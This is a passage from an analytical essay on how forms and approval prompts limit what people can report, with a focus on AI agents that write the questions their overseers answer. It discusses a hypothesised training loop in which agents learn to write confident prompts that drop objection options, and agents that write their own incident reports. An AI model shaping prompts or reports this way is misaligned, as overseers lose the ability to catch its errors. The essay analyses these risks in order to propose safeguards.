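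The shopkeeper can also decline the request or cancel it by closing the window. The server normally receives only the word "decline" or "cancel", because the format has no field for a reason. A shopkeeper who knows the figure is wrong therefore sends the same reply as one who refuses to pay. The specification suggests that a server might offer alternatives after a refusal, but the reply doesn't show which alternatives would help.

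"Cancel" covers even more situations, including a browser that failed to load the form. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard that lets an agent send forms directly to the user's application, is stricter. An application that cannot display a form must return an error, because "decline" and "cancel" are supposed to represent the user's choice.

A schema can define fields for text, numbers, yes-or-no answers, and one or more choices from a list, and it can limit the length of a text or the size of a number. It cannot contain nested sections. Servers must not use forms to request passwords, access keys or payment details, and must send the user to a separate web page for those. The client must make clear which server is requesting the information.

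These rules protect people's secrets but do not require a list to include "other". A developer could add an optional text field where the shopkeeper could write "duplicate sale", so the developer, not the protocol, is responsible if that answer is missing. One of the specification's examples asks for an age and accepts nothing below 18. A 17-year-old can leave that field blank because it is optional, but if a developer made it compulsory, the 17-year-old would have to lie or decline the whole form.

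Lists in these forms originally allowed only one choice. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced multiple choices increased the possible replies to a list of three options from three to as many as eight, so a person could give more information to the system they were supervising. The proposal's security entry reads "No security implications identified", which is reasonable if security means protection from attackers but leaves out this effect on supervision.

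### Questions that a model writes during a task

A developer can write an elicitation form into a server's code, so a reviewer can read it before release and every user gets the same form. The protocol also allows a server to have a model write the form's schema during a task, and the person filling in the form might not notice any difference.

In coding agents, the model normally writes the questions it asks users. Anthropic does not let developers add their own questions to those Claude generates. A reviewer who inspected such an application before release would find the limits on the number of questions and options, but none of the questions.

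OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for connecting other software to its coding agent Codex, describes an experimental tool for asking one to three short questions. *Feat*, a January 2026 change to the Codex code, shows instructions telling the model to offer two or three mutually exclusive choices, put the one it recommends first, and add "(Recommended)" to its label.

Labeling an option as recommended may help a user who knows less than the agent, and it is more transparent than preselecting that option. But the label also hints at what to choose, and such hints are one possible reason defaults changed what doctors ordered in the prescribing trials. If the agent has misunderstood the situation, every option may be wrong, including the one it recommends.

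Products differ in whether users can give an answer the model did not list.

| System | Who writes the options | Answers outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Usually a developer, possibly a model | Only if the schema has a text field |
| Anthropic's question tool | The model | If the developer adds "Other" |
| OpenAI's question tool | The model | If the question is set to allow them |
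| LangChain's question tool | The model | Always |
| OpenClaw | The model | Yes, for ordinary decisions |

*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test version of Codex from September 2026 in which the agent keeps working after asking the user a question. The user can answer later or skip the question, and the agent gets no reply if the user skips it. This could save hours on a long task, but the agent may act on a guess before the answer arrives. The interface also adds an "Other" field to lists of choices and drops any label longer than 512 bytes, so a user may not see every option the model wrote.

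Approval prompts usually have a fixed set of replies, while the model supplies the action and often a description of it. Codex lets the user accept a file change once, accept such changes for the whole session, decline, or cancel. Accepting for the session saves effort but also approves changes the user has not yet seen.

Unlike the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's software has a place for the reason behind a refusal. But the sample program in Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* always fills it with "User denied this action". Another sample blocks any command that appears to delete files and tells Claude that the user asked for an archive instead, without asking the user anything. These are short demonstrations for developers to adapt, but a developer who copied them unchanged would lose the user's reason for refusing and report a request the user never made.

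Some tools generate more of the interface. Developers can have Claude attach a visual mock-up to each answer, for example to compare page layouts. Claude omits the mock-up when it judges that a picture would not help. In September, OpenAI (2026) released a plugin that creates interactive dashboards from a company's data on request. If a manager asks about sales and the dashboard leaves out returns, a product that customers keep sending back could look like a success. The manager can ask follow-up questions and supply the team's own definitions of its measures, but must first suspect that something is missing.

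### Clio: categories for conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system of the same name for finding out what people use Claude for without having staff read millions of conversations. A model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups them using a standard method called *k-means*. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description for it. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.

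Nobody has to decide Clio's categories in advance, so staff can discover uses they had not thought to look for. Among a million conversations, it found groups about interpreting dreams and running fantasy role-playing games. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

K-means assigns every item to a group, however poorly it fits. An unusual conversation therefore goes into the nearest group, just as an unusual answer does on a form with no "other" option. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may group rare topics badly and give varied groups titles that are too broad.

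For general research, Clio also discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. This protects users but hides rare activities. Anthropic does not apply these two safeguards in safety investigations, where authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Even then, Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations.

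To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations from a known set of categories. Clio placed them in the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that it can recover a scheme already in the data. Real conversations, however, may belong to two categories or to none. The test also could not show whether different categories would have been more useful to the people reading the results.

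Anthropic treats Clio's groups as leads for people to follow up, and in 2024 it did not act against accounts on the basis of the groups alone. In one case, Clio grouped requests for search-engine keywords from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. Someone filling in a form with a "violates policy" box for each conversation would probably have missed the abuse, because it was visible only across conversations.

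Anthropic also used Clio to check its automatic safety filters. A Claude model rated how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated these ratings as correct. Comparing the filters' results with the ratings showed that the filters wrongly flagged groups of conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The comparison could not reveal mistakes that the filters and the rating model both made. In November 2025, Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* still described the system as in use.

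### Consult: themes for public consultations

The British government runs hundreds of public consultations a year, in which departments invite comments on their proposals. Its Incubator for AI built Consult to sort the written answers. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes three steps. Software first lists the common themes in the answers to each question. The officials running the consultation then choose from this list and can add, edit or remove themes. Finally, a language model assigns one or more of the approved themes to each answer. Officials see how often each theme occurs and can still read the original answers.

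The officials' approval is a more substantial check than a reviewer clicking "yes" on a finished report. But the officials work for the department whose proposal the public is commenting on, so some distinctions may suit them better than others, as was also true when people did all the sorting.

In the evaluation, 125 reviewers checked the themes Consult assigned to 87,738 answers from a consultation on reforming disability benefits. The main measure, the *F1 score*, is twice the number of themes that Consult and a reviewer share, divided by the number Consult assigned plus the number the reviewer assigned. If Consult assigns A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged on 73% of answers, and pairs of reviewers chose identical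 themes on 65%.

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult performs at least as well as a human process. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because reviewers began with Consult's themes already ticked. If two reviewers each keep 80% of its suggestions and make their changes independently, each matches Consult on 80% of answers, but both keep its suggestion on only 64%. Unless the reviewers often make the same changes, their answers will match Consult's more often than they match each other's, even if Consult's themes are mediocre. Officials also gave further feedback on the themes between the two rounds of checking.

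In the main round, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. Agreement was much lower at first on answers that arrived through a separate campaign website. Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two groups of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later round with single reviewers, Consult scored 0.86. The improvement could have come from better themes or from reviewers making fewer changes. A blind test, in which people sort the answers without seeing the software's choices, would help separate these explanations. The Department for Transport included one when it evaluated a similar tool of its own.

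Reviewers could mark an answer as "none of the above" if it raised a subject that was not on the list, and did so for 4.5% of answers. Consult had no such option, although it could leave an answer without a theme. Incubator for AI reasonably takes the low figure as reassurance that the list missed no common subject. But it still amounts to roughly 3,200 answers in the main round, and somebody would have to read them to learn whether a few hundred made the same unexpected point. The rate was almost identical for people who reported a disability and people who did not, at 4.4%.

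For most policy purposes, the order of the themes matters more than exact counts. Reviewers' corrections moved the average theme by only half a place in the ranking for its question. This calculation left out themes that applied to less than 5% of answers, so it may not cover a serious objection from a small group. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026), about a consultation on cosmetic procedures, also reports nearly identical rankings, with a lower F1 score of 0.76.

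The amount of human checking has varied. The median check in the disability consultation took 19 seconds. Horton (2025) reports that in a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 answers in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per answer, so they can hardly have read them all. In a smaller exercise with 800 responses, Incubator for AI found that officials still had to read every response to write the full report.

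Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, as archived in September 2026, says the team is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations, cannot take on new ones, and plans a wider release in 2027.

### Whether AI designers differ from human ones

Human designers also leave possible answers off forms, so the case for treating AI designers differently has to rest on something else. One possible difference is that a model can write new questions for each person and moment, whereas a tax return is the same for everyone. The model can then ask about the shopkeeper's actual £400, but reviewers have no single form to approve, and answers to differently worded questions are hard to add together. A designer with its own aims could also use this flexibility to learn what each person will accept, which Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter has to know.

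Questions also vary when doctors and benefits clerks improvise them, but the scale is new because a flaw in one model could affect thousands of conversations on the same day. A model is easier to study than a clerk, though, because a researcher can give it the same case a hundred times and a company can save every question it generates.

Another possible difference is that the same system may both write the form and read the answers. In Anthropic's question tool, the user's selection goes back to the Claude model that wrote the options, so a false assumption behind the options can also affect how the model reads the answer. An organisation with separate people for designing forms, dealing with the public and analysing results has more chances to notice such a mistake, although the Post Office had many people and still failed to correct Horizon.

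A developer can reduce this risk by giving the answers to a different model, but that would catch fewer errors if both models had learned the same assumptions from similar data.

Most worryingly, people's responses could train the next version of the designer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears people down. Users who face repeated approval prompts stop paying close attention and may eventually lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents by measures such as completed tasks and users' disapproval. If they count a tired person's quick approval as a success, training will favour whatever made approval easy, such as a confident summary or a plan that leaves out the complications.

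Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them harmful. With a detailed prompt, the owner approves the 90 harmless ones and stops the rest. With a short, confident prompt, the owner approves 98 and stops only two of the harmful ones. Training that rewards approvals will favour the short prompt, even though it let eight harmful actions through. A model could likewise learn to leave out an option such as "this figure is wrong", because choosing it doesn't count as approval. This can happen even if neither the model nor the developer aims to weaken oversight.

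Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop in a position paper, not an experimental study. They cite research on fatigue, loss of skill and people's preference for agreeable models, but do not show that training on approvals has made any agent's prompts worse. The loop also requires a developer to use approvals as a reward without checking them against something else. They suggest looking for the loop by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

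Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish that people will fail to adapt. Another objection is that training on human preferences can fix the problem, because users can give low ratings to prompts that undermine their judgment. They respond that users often prefer fluent, reassuring output even when it makes them less critical. They would accept approvals as a training signal only if developers audited the approvals against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing the system.

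The documentation for these products shows that forms can vary and that one model can both write the question and read the answer. It is not known whether either makes forms worse than the ones people design. The mechanism for the training loop is plausible, but there is no direct evidence yet that the loop has occurred.

### Letting people answer in their own words

An optimist could reply that AI could make fixed answers less necessary. Organisations adopted them partly because nobody had time to read 50,000 letters. Consult can now sort that many in about two hours, so a department could let people write what they like and still get its totals. Similarly, the shopkeeper could type "I think that sale is in there twice" to an agent, and a current model would easily understand it.

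Models also make it easy to re-sort the original answers if officials later need to distinguish two kinds of objection. If people had only ticked boxes, officials would have to ask everyone again.

People usually don't see the categories that software assigns to their written answers. DSIT, the British technology department, notes in its public record for Consult that no citizens interact with the tool. Unlike someone who ticks a box, someone who writes a paragraph may never learn that the software counted it towards a theme they disagree with. Showing people the chosen category would help, although respondents in the chatbot experiment by Barari and colleagues accepted many categories that human coders rejected.

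An open question can also contain an assumption. One question on the campaign website asked what impact losing PIP, a disability benefit, would have on the respondent or someone they cared for. People could write anything in reply, but the wording led them to describe a loss, and someone who expected to keep the benefit had no obvious way to answer.

For an approval prompt, the system must also be able to act on what the person writes. If the accounting software accepts only "cash", "bank transfer" or "next month's drawings", the agent still has to choose one of the three or stop, whatever the person writes.

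## Rules on who may design a form and what it must contain

An AI agent's developer mostly determines whether a person can give the agent an answer that is not on its list. Governments have regulated other forms for decades. American law controls who may ask the public questions, and European law specifies some of what certain forms must contain.

### Permission to ask

The US Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress rewrote in 1995, applies when a federal agency wants information from ten or more people, companies or other bodies. *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Mechanick, 2025) traces the Act to complaints in the 1930s about the number of reports businesses had to file. The Act aims to reduce the burden of answering and to make the answers more useful.

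An agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, explaining what it wants to ask, whom it will ask, why, and how long answering should take. The public has 60 days to comment. The agency then sends the form, with any changes, to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the president's executive office. It also publishes a second notice, and the public has at least 30 more days to send comments to OMB.

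Under section 3507 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, OMB has 60 days to decide whether to approve an agency's form. If OMB misses the deadline, the agency may assume approval and use the form for up to a year. If OMB approves the form, the approval lasts at most three years. The form must display a control number, and the agency can't make a substantive change without asking OMB again. If OMB rejects a form or demands a substantive change, it must publish its reasons.

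Section 3512 of the U.S. Code protects people who ignore an unapproved form. Nobody can penalise them for not answering if the form lacks a valid control number, or if the agency didn't tell them that they need not answer a form without one. They can raise this defence at any stage of the agency's proceedings or in court. eCFR's *§ 1320.6 Public protection* requires a "currently valid" number, so an expired one isn't enough. The protection doesn't depend on the quality of the questions, so someone who finds no true answer on an approved form can't use it.

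Most agencies allow six to nine months for approval, according to *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, which OMB's review office maintains. Mechanick, who used to work in that office, cites estimates that only 7% to 9% of forms attract any public comment, and that OMB improves a few hundred of the few thousand it reviews each year. Some agencies give up on collecting useful information because approval takes so long. Watching a dozen people use a draft form would probably reveal more mistakes than a public notice that gets no comments, but for years some officials believed they needed approval for such testing, although OMB considered most of it exempt.

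An outside reviewer can still notice things the agency doesn't. Mechanick describes how an OMB official worked with the Social Security Administration to put its disability recertification process online and prefill applicants' earlier answers. In another case, OMB approved a form for people who had been overpaid only after the same agency agreed to work on the causes of the overpayments.

The Act would not cover some changes an AI designer might make. OMB's guidance exempts changes to a form's "look and feel" that don't alter the type of information collected or add to the burden. Reordering a dropdown list could qualify, yet the list on Texas's electronic death certificates probably led to dozens of false records of pregnancy. The Act also applies to identical questions asked of ten or more people. If an agency's AI system worded its questions differently for each applicant, the agency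 could argue that it needed no approval.

### A schema changed in public

People care about the race and ethnicity categories on federal forms and disagree over them. The 1997 rules let people choose more than one race but kept a separate question on Hispanic or Latino ethnicity. OMB (2024) combined the two questions in March 2024 into one that accepts several answers. It also separated "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White" and required agencies to collect more detailed answers unless they obtain an exemption.

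The review began in June 2022. Officials published proposals in January 2023, received more than 20,000 comments, scheduled 94 listening sessions and held three online meetings that about 3,350 people joined. They could also draw on a 2015 experiment in which the Census Bureau tested different questions on a sample of 1.2 million homes. The bureau re-interviewed respondents in about 75,000 cases to learn how they understood the questions and preferred to identify.

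Many commenters found the two old questions confusing, especially for Hispanic people who did not identify with any of the listed races. Some of these people left the race question blank or ended up under "Some Other Race" where a form had that category. Opponents of a single question feared that many Afro-Latino people would choose only "Hispanic or Latino" and be undercounted. The new form lets people select a race as well, but the old form prompted them to do so by asking about race separately. Most comments on the subject supported the combined question.

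An open process can still produce forms without a residual category. Under the 1997 standards, a federal form could offer "Some Other Race" only if a statute required it, as one does for the census. Such a limit helps make figures from different agencies comparable, which is the purpose of the standards.

The 2024 notice gave agencies until March 2029 to change their existing forms, almost seven years after the review began. An AI agent that needs to ask a question could not wait that long. But OMB published the old categories, the new ones, its reasons and the date, so a statistician who sees the number of white Americans fall will know to check whether the change in the form caused it.

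### European rules on content

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets minimum requirements in Article 16 for the forms people use to report illegal content to companies that host it. Companies do not need approval for their forms under the Act. The form must be easy to find and use. It must let people explain why they think the content is illegal, say exactly where it is, give their name and email address, and confirm that they are acting in good faith. People reporting child sexual abuse material need not identify themselves. The company must then tell the person what it decided and how to challenge the decision. A form hidden from the posts, as Facebook's was in Germany, would be hard to defend under Article 16.

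Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples include making one choice more prominent, asking users again after they have chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The duty falls on the platform, so a shopping platform could not excuse a manipulative page by pointing out that a model wrote it. But the article does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law, and small companies are generally exempt. An agent that asks its owner for permission to delete files is probably not an online platform, so the ban would not cover it.

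The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering approval prompts. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess claims for benefits, and requires interface tools that let people oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. The supplier must build these measures in before selling the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the customer to put in place.

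Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

The article has no rule about who writes what the overseer sees. A recruitment system could write the summary that a manager reads when deciding whether to overrule the system. The supplier would still have to show that the manager could oversee the system effectively. But this duty applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary coding or bookkeeping agent is unlikely to count as one.

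### Proposals from designers

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a paper from December 2025, argue that regulators should use interfaces to control agents, much as several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. A required button can force a company to change the system behind it, because the button has to work. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that a law could require:

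- a visible record of the agent's reasoning and actions
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over
- a mode in which the user must watch sensitive steps
- rules that users can set themselves
- a memory that users can inspect and correct
- a display showing whether the agent is still confined to its safe testing area

Feng and colleagues would start with features that companies have little reason to add voluntarily. Many products already show an agent's reasoning, for example, but few show whether its confinement is working. By the same logic, a dispute option deserves attention even though it is not among the six features, since a company that wants fewer interruptions has little reason to offer one. Feng and colleagues did not test the features with users, but they recommend doing so because interface rules can backfire.

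A rule about buttons does not cover the text an AI system writes next to them. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, February 2026) describes software that writes medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities or poor sight. The model works within approved templates. Automatic checks then measure how readable the text is and compare it with the medical record. If the dose differs or a warning is missing, a person must review the instructions before the patient sees them. The software logs each decision, and supervisors use the results to revise the rules.

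This spares reviewers from reading everything, but if the record omits a drug the patient takes, the instructions can match the record, pass the checks and still be dangerous. Jerry and colleagues built the system but report no user study.

An overseer who notices a problem needs a way to intervene. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a book chapter that Herrmann (2026) posted in July, argues that an emergency stop is often too drastic. Some lorry drivers, for example, switch off their automatic brakes near motorway entrances, where the brakes react to merging cars, and then forget to switch them on again. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time. Similarly, a shopkeeper could reject one month's figure without shutting down the bookkeeping agent.

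Herrmann distinguishes such an intervention, which affects one case or a limited period, from a permanent change to the system. Repeated use of the same intervention is a reason to consider a permanent change, so the software should record each intervention and let people explain it. Employees also need managers who will support them when they reject the system's output. The chapter is conceptual, and Herrmann acknowledges that no complete interface of this kind exists yet and that laboratory tests are difficult because people intervene when something unexpected happens.

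Of the four papers, only *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, October 2025) involved people who did an oversight task. Twelve people took part in its workshops, in four groups of three. All had experience of marking student work in psychology or computer science. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again, then realised they could not finish. Many found the work frustrating or boring.

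The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. All four added ways to sort or group the answers, so that overseers could focus on the most important ones, such as those from students just below the pass mark. Two groups removed the choice to accept or reject each mark and kept only a button to finish the whole task, because the individual choices encouraged people to mark everything again.

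That is a sensible response to their experience, but it removes information from the record. If an overseer leaves a mark unchanged, an auditor can't tell whether they read the answer and agreed or never opened it. The software could log which answers the overseer opened, although that wouldn't prove they read them. Faas and colleagues turned the results into twelve points for designers to consider, but nobody tested whether the paper designs helped people find more errors.

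### Five constraints on a designing agent

These laws and papers, and the earlier evidence about forms, suggest five constraints on agents that design forms. Most of these constraints already exist in part.

| Constraint | Law | Practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free-text exit | EU forms for reporting illegal content must accept an explanation | LangChain's question tool always accepts one | Require it on every form an agent writes |
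| A fixed dispute and stop control | EU high-risk systems will need a way to stop them | The Model Context Protocol requires ways to decline and cancel | Add a dispute control, and stop the agent altering either |
| Approval of schema changes by someone else | Required for US federal forms | Officials approve the themes in Consult | Extend it to agents' schemas |
| Published versions | US agencies must give notice of new and revised forms | The Model Context Protocol publishes dated versions of its rules | Publish or keep every version of an agent's forms |
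| No agent designs the form by which it is judged | No direct rule | Codex fixes the replies to its approval prompts | Fix the questions and the evidence as well |

A free-text box would let the shopkeeper write "duplicate sale" when all three listed answers are wrong. Somebody has to read the replies, which takes time, and people may include private details. The main argument against the box is that few people will use it, as Pew's election survey suggests. An agent should therefore also list the objections it can predict, such as "this figure is wrong". The box is still worth having for errors that nobody predicted, since a single reply may reveal one. It helps only if the agent stops when it can't act on a reply, instead of choosing the nearest option. Where comparable totals matter, as with the race categories, a form can place the box beside the fixed answers without changing the count.

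The dispute and stop controls address a different failure, in which the agent decides what refusing means. If an agent can make "cancel" undo earlier work, users may approve a worse proposal to keep that work. The application, not the model, should therefore draw both controls and give them fixed meanings. "Stop" would prevent further action and leave finished work alone. "Dispute" would record disagreement and prevent the agent from treating the matter as settled.

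Stopping an agent can leave a job half done, and Feng and colleagues note that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent should finish its current step. Delay can also do harm, as it might have done to the four patients whose treatment the warfarin block held up. A dispute button takes up little space even where developers may object that it makes no sense, such as when an agent asks which colour the user prefers. An agent that could remove the button from harmless questions could also remove it from important ones. The agent would still write the text around the buttons, so it could discourage people from using them by warning that stopping might lose their work.

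Requiring someone else to approve the form would make it harder for an agent to drop an answer because it leads to refusals, whether on purpose or because it has learned to from feedback. The reviewer needs some independence. Under the US Code, OMB may delegate approval to an official inside an agency only if that official is sufficiently independent of the programme requesting the information.

An agent in the middle of a task can't wait for a committee to approve each form. American practice offers a partial solution, because OMB can approve a plan for many similar surveys at once and then let the agency run them without new rounds of public comment. A company could likewise approve a template for questions about debts, which always includes the option "this figure is wrong", and let the agent fill in the amount. A person would only need to check questions that don't fit the template. If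 an agent wrote 1,000 questions a day and each check took 20 seconds, checking them all would take more than five and a half hours. If 5% didn't fit a template, checking only those would take about 17 minutes. Reviewers may still approve carelessly, but they are more likely to pay attention to 50 questions than to 1,000. A company could also adopt the American protection and refuse to hold an answer against anyone if the form had no approval.

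Publishing each version of a form would help people distinguish a change in the world from a change in the form. Researchers could estimate the effect of the pregnancy checkbox because they knew when each state had adopted it. They couldn't do the same for an agent that rewrites its questions every week without keeping the old ones. Storage is cheap, but many questions contain personal details, and applicants could study a published benefits form to learn which answers succeed. A company could publish the templates and show the individual questions only to auditors and the people who answered them. Hardly anyone comments on federal forms even now, so few people may read the published versions. They would still be useful, because one researcher could use them years later to correct a figure that thousands of people rely on.

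The last constraint concerns conflicts of interest. An agent that writes its own incident report or approval prompt can choose which facts the overseer sees, and it may benefit if the overseer finds nothing wrong. Fixed "approve" and "decline" buttons do not prevent this if the agent also writes the description above them. Someone else should therefore set the questions the agent must answer about its work, such as what it changed, whether anyone can undo the change, and what it did not check.

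The main drawback of a separate designer is that it will know less about the task. The agent may be the only one to have noticed that a file is the last copy, and a standard form might have no field for that. The agent should be able to add such facts in a section that the overseer can recognise as the agent's own account, but not remove or reword the standard questions. Separation prevents the agent from gaining by leaving out a question whose answer would count against it. However, a second model will probably share the agent's assumptions, and separation can't correct those. People also design forms that protect themselves.

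## Ways to audit a form for what it hides

A form from an independent designer can still lack the answer somebody needs, so people have to test it. The easiest test, searching the completed records for gaps and contradictions, can't reveal a missing answer. If the shopkeeper with the false £400 shortfall picks "cash", the record will be wrong but still complete and consistent.

The Census Bureau's *Appendix A2*, a guide to testing questionnaires, requires the bureau's staff to test new survey questions, for instance by interviewing respondents or by randomly assigning them to one of two versions and comparing the results. Analysing blanks, refusals and the spread of answers can be useful, according to the guide, but does not meet the requirement.

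Medical researchers have measured how much an auditor can miss by reading only the records. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a review, describes a study that compared patients' records with audio recordings of their visits. The records included 83% of the blood pressure measurements, but only 31% of the smoking advice and 29% of the alcohol counselling. A hospital that relied on its records would have underestimated how often its doctors gave advice on smoking, and would have needed a source other than the form to correct the figure.

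### Walking through hard cases

Before a form goes into use, people with difficult cases can try to enter them. Survey researchers do something similar in a *cognitive interview*, in which a person answers a draft question and then explains what they were thinking. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 2 Addendum* sets the standards for these interviews at American agencies. Researchers choose people for their circumstances rather than at random. To test a question about disability, for example, they would interview people with a known disability and some without one. They follow an interview guide and keep records that let an outsider trace each finding back to an interview. When a problem appears, the addendum advises them to pause, rewrite the question and test it again.

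An auditor could test the bookkeeping agent's question by asking shopkeepers who have dealt with a duplicate sale, a theft or a bank error to try to enter what happened. The auditor would write down what each shopkeeper wanted to report, which answer they chose, and what an overseer would conclude from the record alone. If the overseer would get the facts wrong, the form needs another answer option.

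Interviewing people about a form can reveal misunderstandings that nobody would notice in the totals. Before a large test in 2015, the Census Bureau considered asking people which "categories" described them. Bentley and Jones (2017), who worked on the test, report that some people interviewed in Spanish took *categorías* to mean a ranking or a social hierarchy. The bureau chose "race or ethnicity" instead.

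A handful of interviews is not enough to find most problems. In *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006), Blair, Conrad and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 survey questions and held 90 interviews, which uncovered 210 different problems. In repeated samples drawn from the 90, five interviews found 46 problems on average, 15 found 93, and 50 found 169. Small samples were better at finding serious problems than minor ones but still missed some serious ones. The Census Bureau's guide cites an estimate that four or five people find 80% of usability problems in software. Blair and colleagues tested only one set of questions, but they give a good reason not to apply that estimate to questionnaires: a survey has to suit a wider range of people.

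When only a few people are available to test a form, choosing them at random can leave problems undiscovered. If 5% of users would run into a particular problem, there is a 46% chance (0.95^15) that none of 15 randomly chosen users will. One person who has already had the problem may be enough to reveal it. Helpline staff can help find such people because they hear from customers whose cases didn't fit the form.

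Agencies still use these interviews. In January 2026 the Census Bureau was seeking to extend its standing permission for them, according to The Census Project's *FRN on Generic Clearance for Questionnaire Pretesting Research* (2026). But an older Census Bureau standard exempted mandatory administrative forms, where a missing answer may have worse consequences for the person than it would in a survey. Nobody appears to have published walk-throughs of an AI agent's approval prompts.

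### Watching how people leave

Once the form is in use, the organisation can count how many people saw each question, answered it, chose "other", skipped it, refused, or closed the page. It also has to read what people wrote under "other", since the count does not show what the form was missing.

The British government used to collect feedback on a page that people reached only after finishing a form successfully. *How good is your service?* (2015), a post on a government design blog, says that this made services "look really good" but left out everyone who got stuck. The government then began asking for feedback at every end point, including error pages, and put a feedback link on every page.

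Services also have to publish a monthly completion rate, which is the number of completed transactions divided by the number started. The rules in *Measuring completion rate* exclude people who leave after failing an eligibility test. Suppose 1,000 people open a form, 100 of them fail a badly worded eligibility question and leave, and 810 of the other 900 finish. The published rate would be 90%, although only 81% of those who opened the form finished it. The rate also counts as complete any form submitted with a false answer because it offered no true one.

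A high rate of "other" or blank answers is a clear warning. *Race Reporting Among the Hispanic Population* found that 8.1% of people who identified as Hispanic in the 2020 US census did not answer the separate question on race, and that the Census Bureau classified another 35.4% as "Some Other Race". Together, more than four in ten reported none of the standard races.

A low rate of "other" answers can mean that the categories fit or that people have settled for a wrong one. In the 2015 test, nearly 80% of people with Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds used a category of that name when the form had one. On forms without it, about 85% of Middle Eastern or North African answers appeared under "White", so anyone checking only "Some Other Race" would have missed most of them. The forms encouraged this by listing "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" as examples of "White".

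Software can also reduce the number of blanks without improving the question. In the same test, 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped the separate race question on paper, compared with about 2% online, where the software asked once more for an answer. Different people respond on paper and online, but the reminder probably explains part of a drop this large, and it did not make the listed races suit people any better.

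An auditor can find out what a low rate means by contacting people who chose the ordinary answers. The Census Bureau calls this a *respondent debriefing* and does it with as few as 20 people or as many as several hundred. When an agent asks the questions, the auditor should also count refusals, closed windows and timeouts separately, because a question can time out when someone is away rather than refusing to answer.

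### A split-ballot test, worked through

To estimate how many reports a form misses, a company can give a random group an open question instead of the form. Suppose 2,000 people complain in a month. The company asks 200 of them "What went wrong?" and provides a blank box. The other 1,800 choose from billing, delay, staff conduct and "other", which has a text box. In the open group, 24 people, or 12%, describe a fault in the company's computer system. In the closed group, 18 people, or 1%, do so under "other".

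If both groups would answer the same way, 216 of the 1,800 people (12%) also had a system fault to report. The closed form recorded 18 of them and missed about 198.

The estimate is rough because the open group is small. The standard error of the 12% is the square root of 0.12 × 0.88 / 200, or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 7.5% to 16.5%. The closed form therefore probably missed between 117 and 279 reports, which even at the low end is more than six times the number it recorded.

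Random selection makes the groups similar, but they may still answer differently. Someone given a blank box may mention a minor fault they wouldn't otherwise have complained about, while someone else may write too little to classify. The company also has to decide whether "it charged me twice" is about billing or the system. It should have the same people sort the text from both groups, without telling them which group each answer came from.

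The company could also give a third group the closed form with "the system made a mistake" added to the list. If about 12% choose it, the company has found a simple fix. Earlier experiments showed that people often choose an answer because it is on the list, so the company should follow up some of these complaints to check for real faults.

The open group will often be too small to reveal rare problems. A fault that affects one person in 200 has a 37% chance of affecting nobody in a group of 200. A random group can safely receive an extra answer on an approval prompt, but no experiment should take away anyone's way to stop the agent.

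Statistical agencies use split-ballot tests on a large scale, as in the 2015 census test. The Census Bureau's guide recommends them when an agency replaces an important form, so the agency can tell the effect of the new form from a real change in the world.

### Following known facts to the overseer's screen

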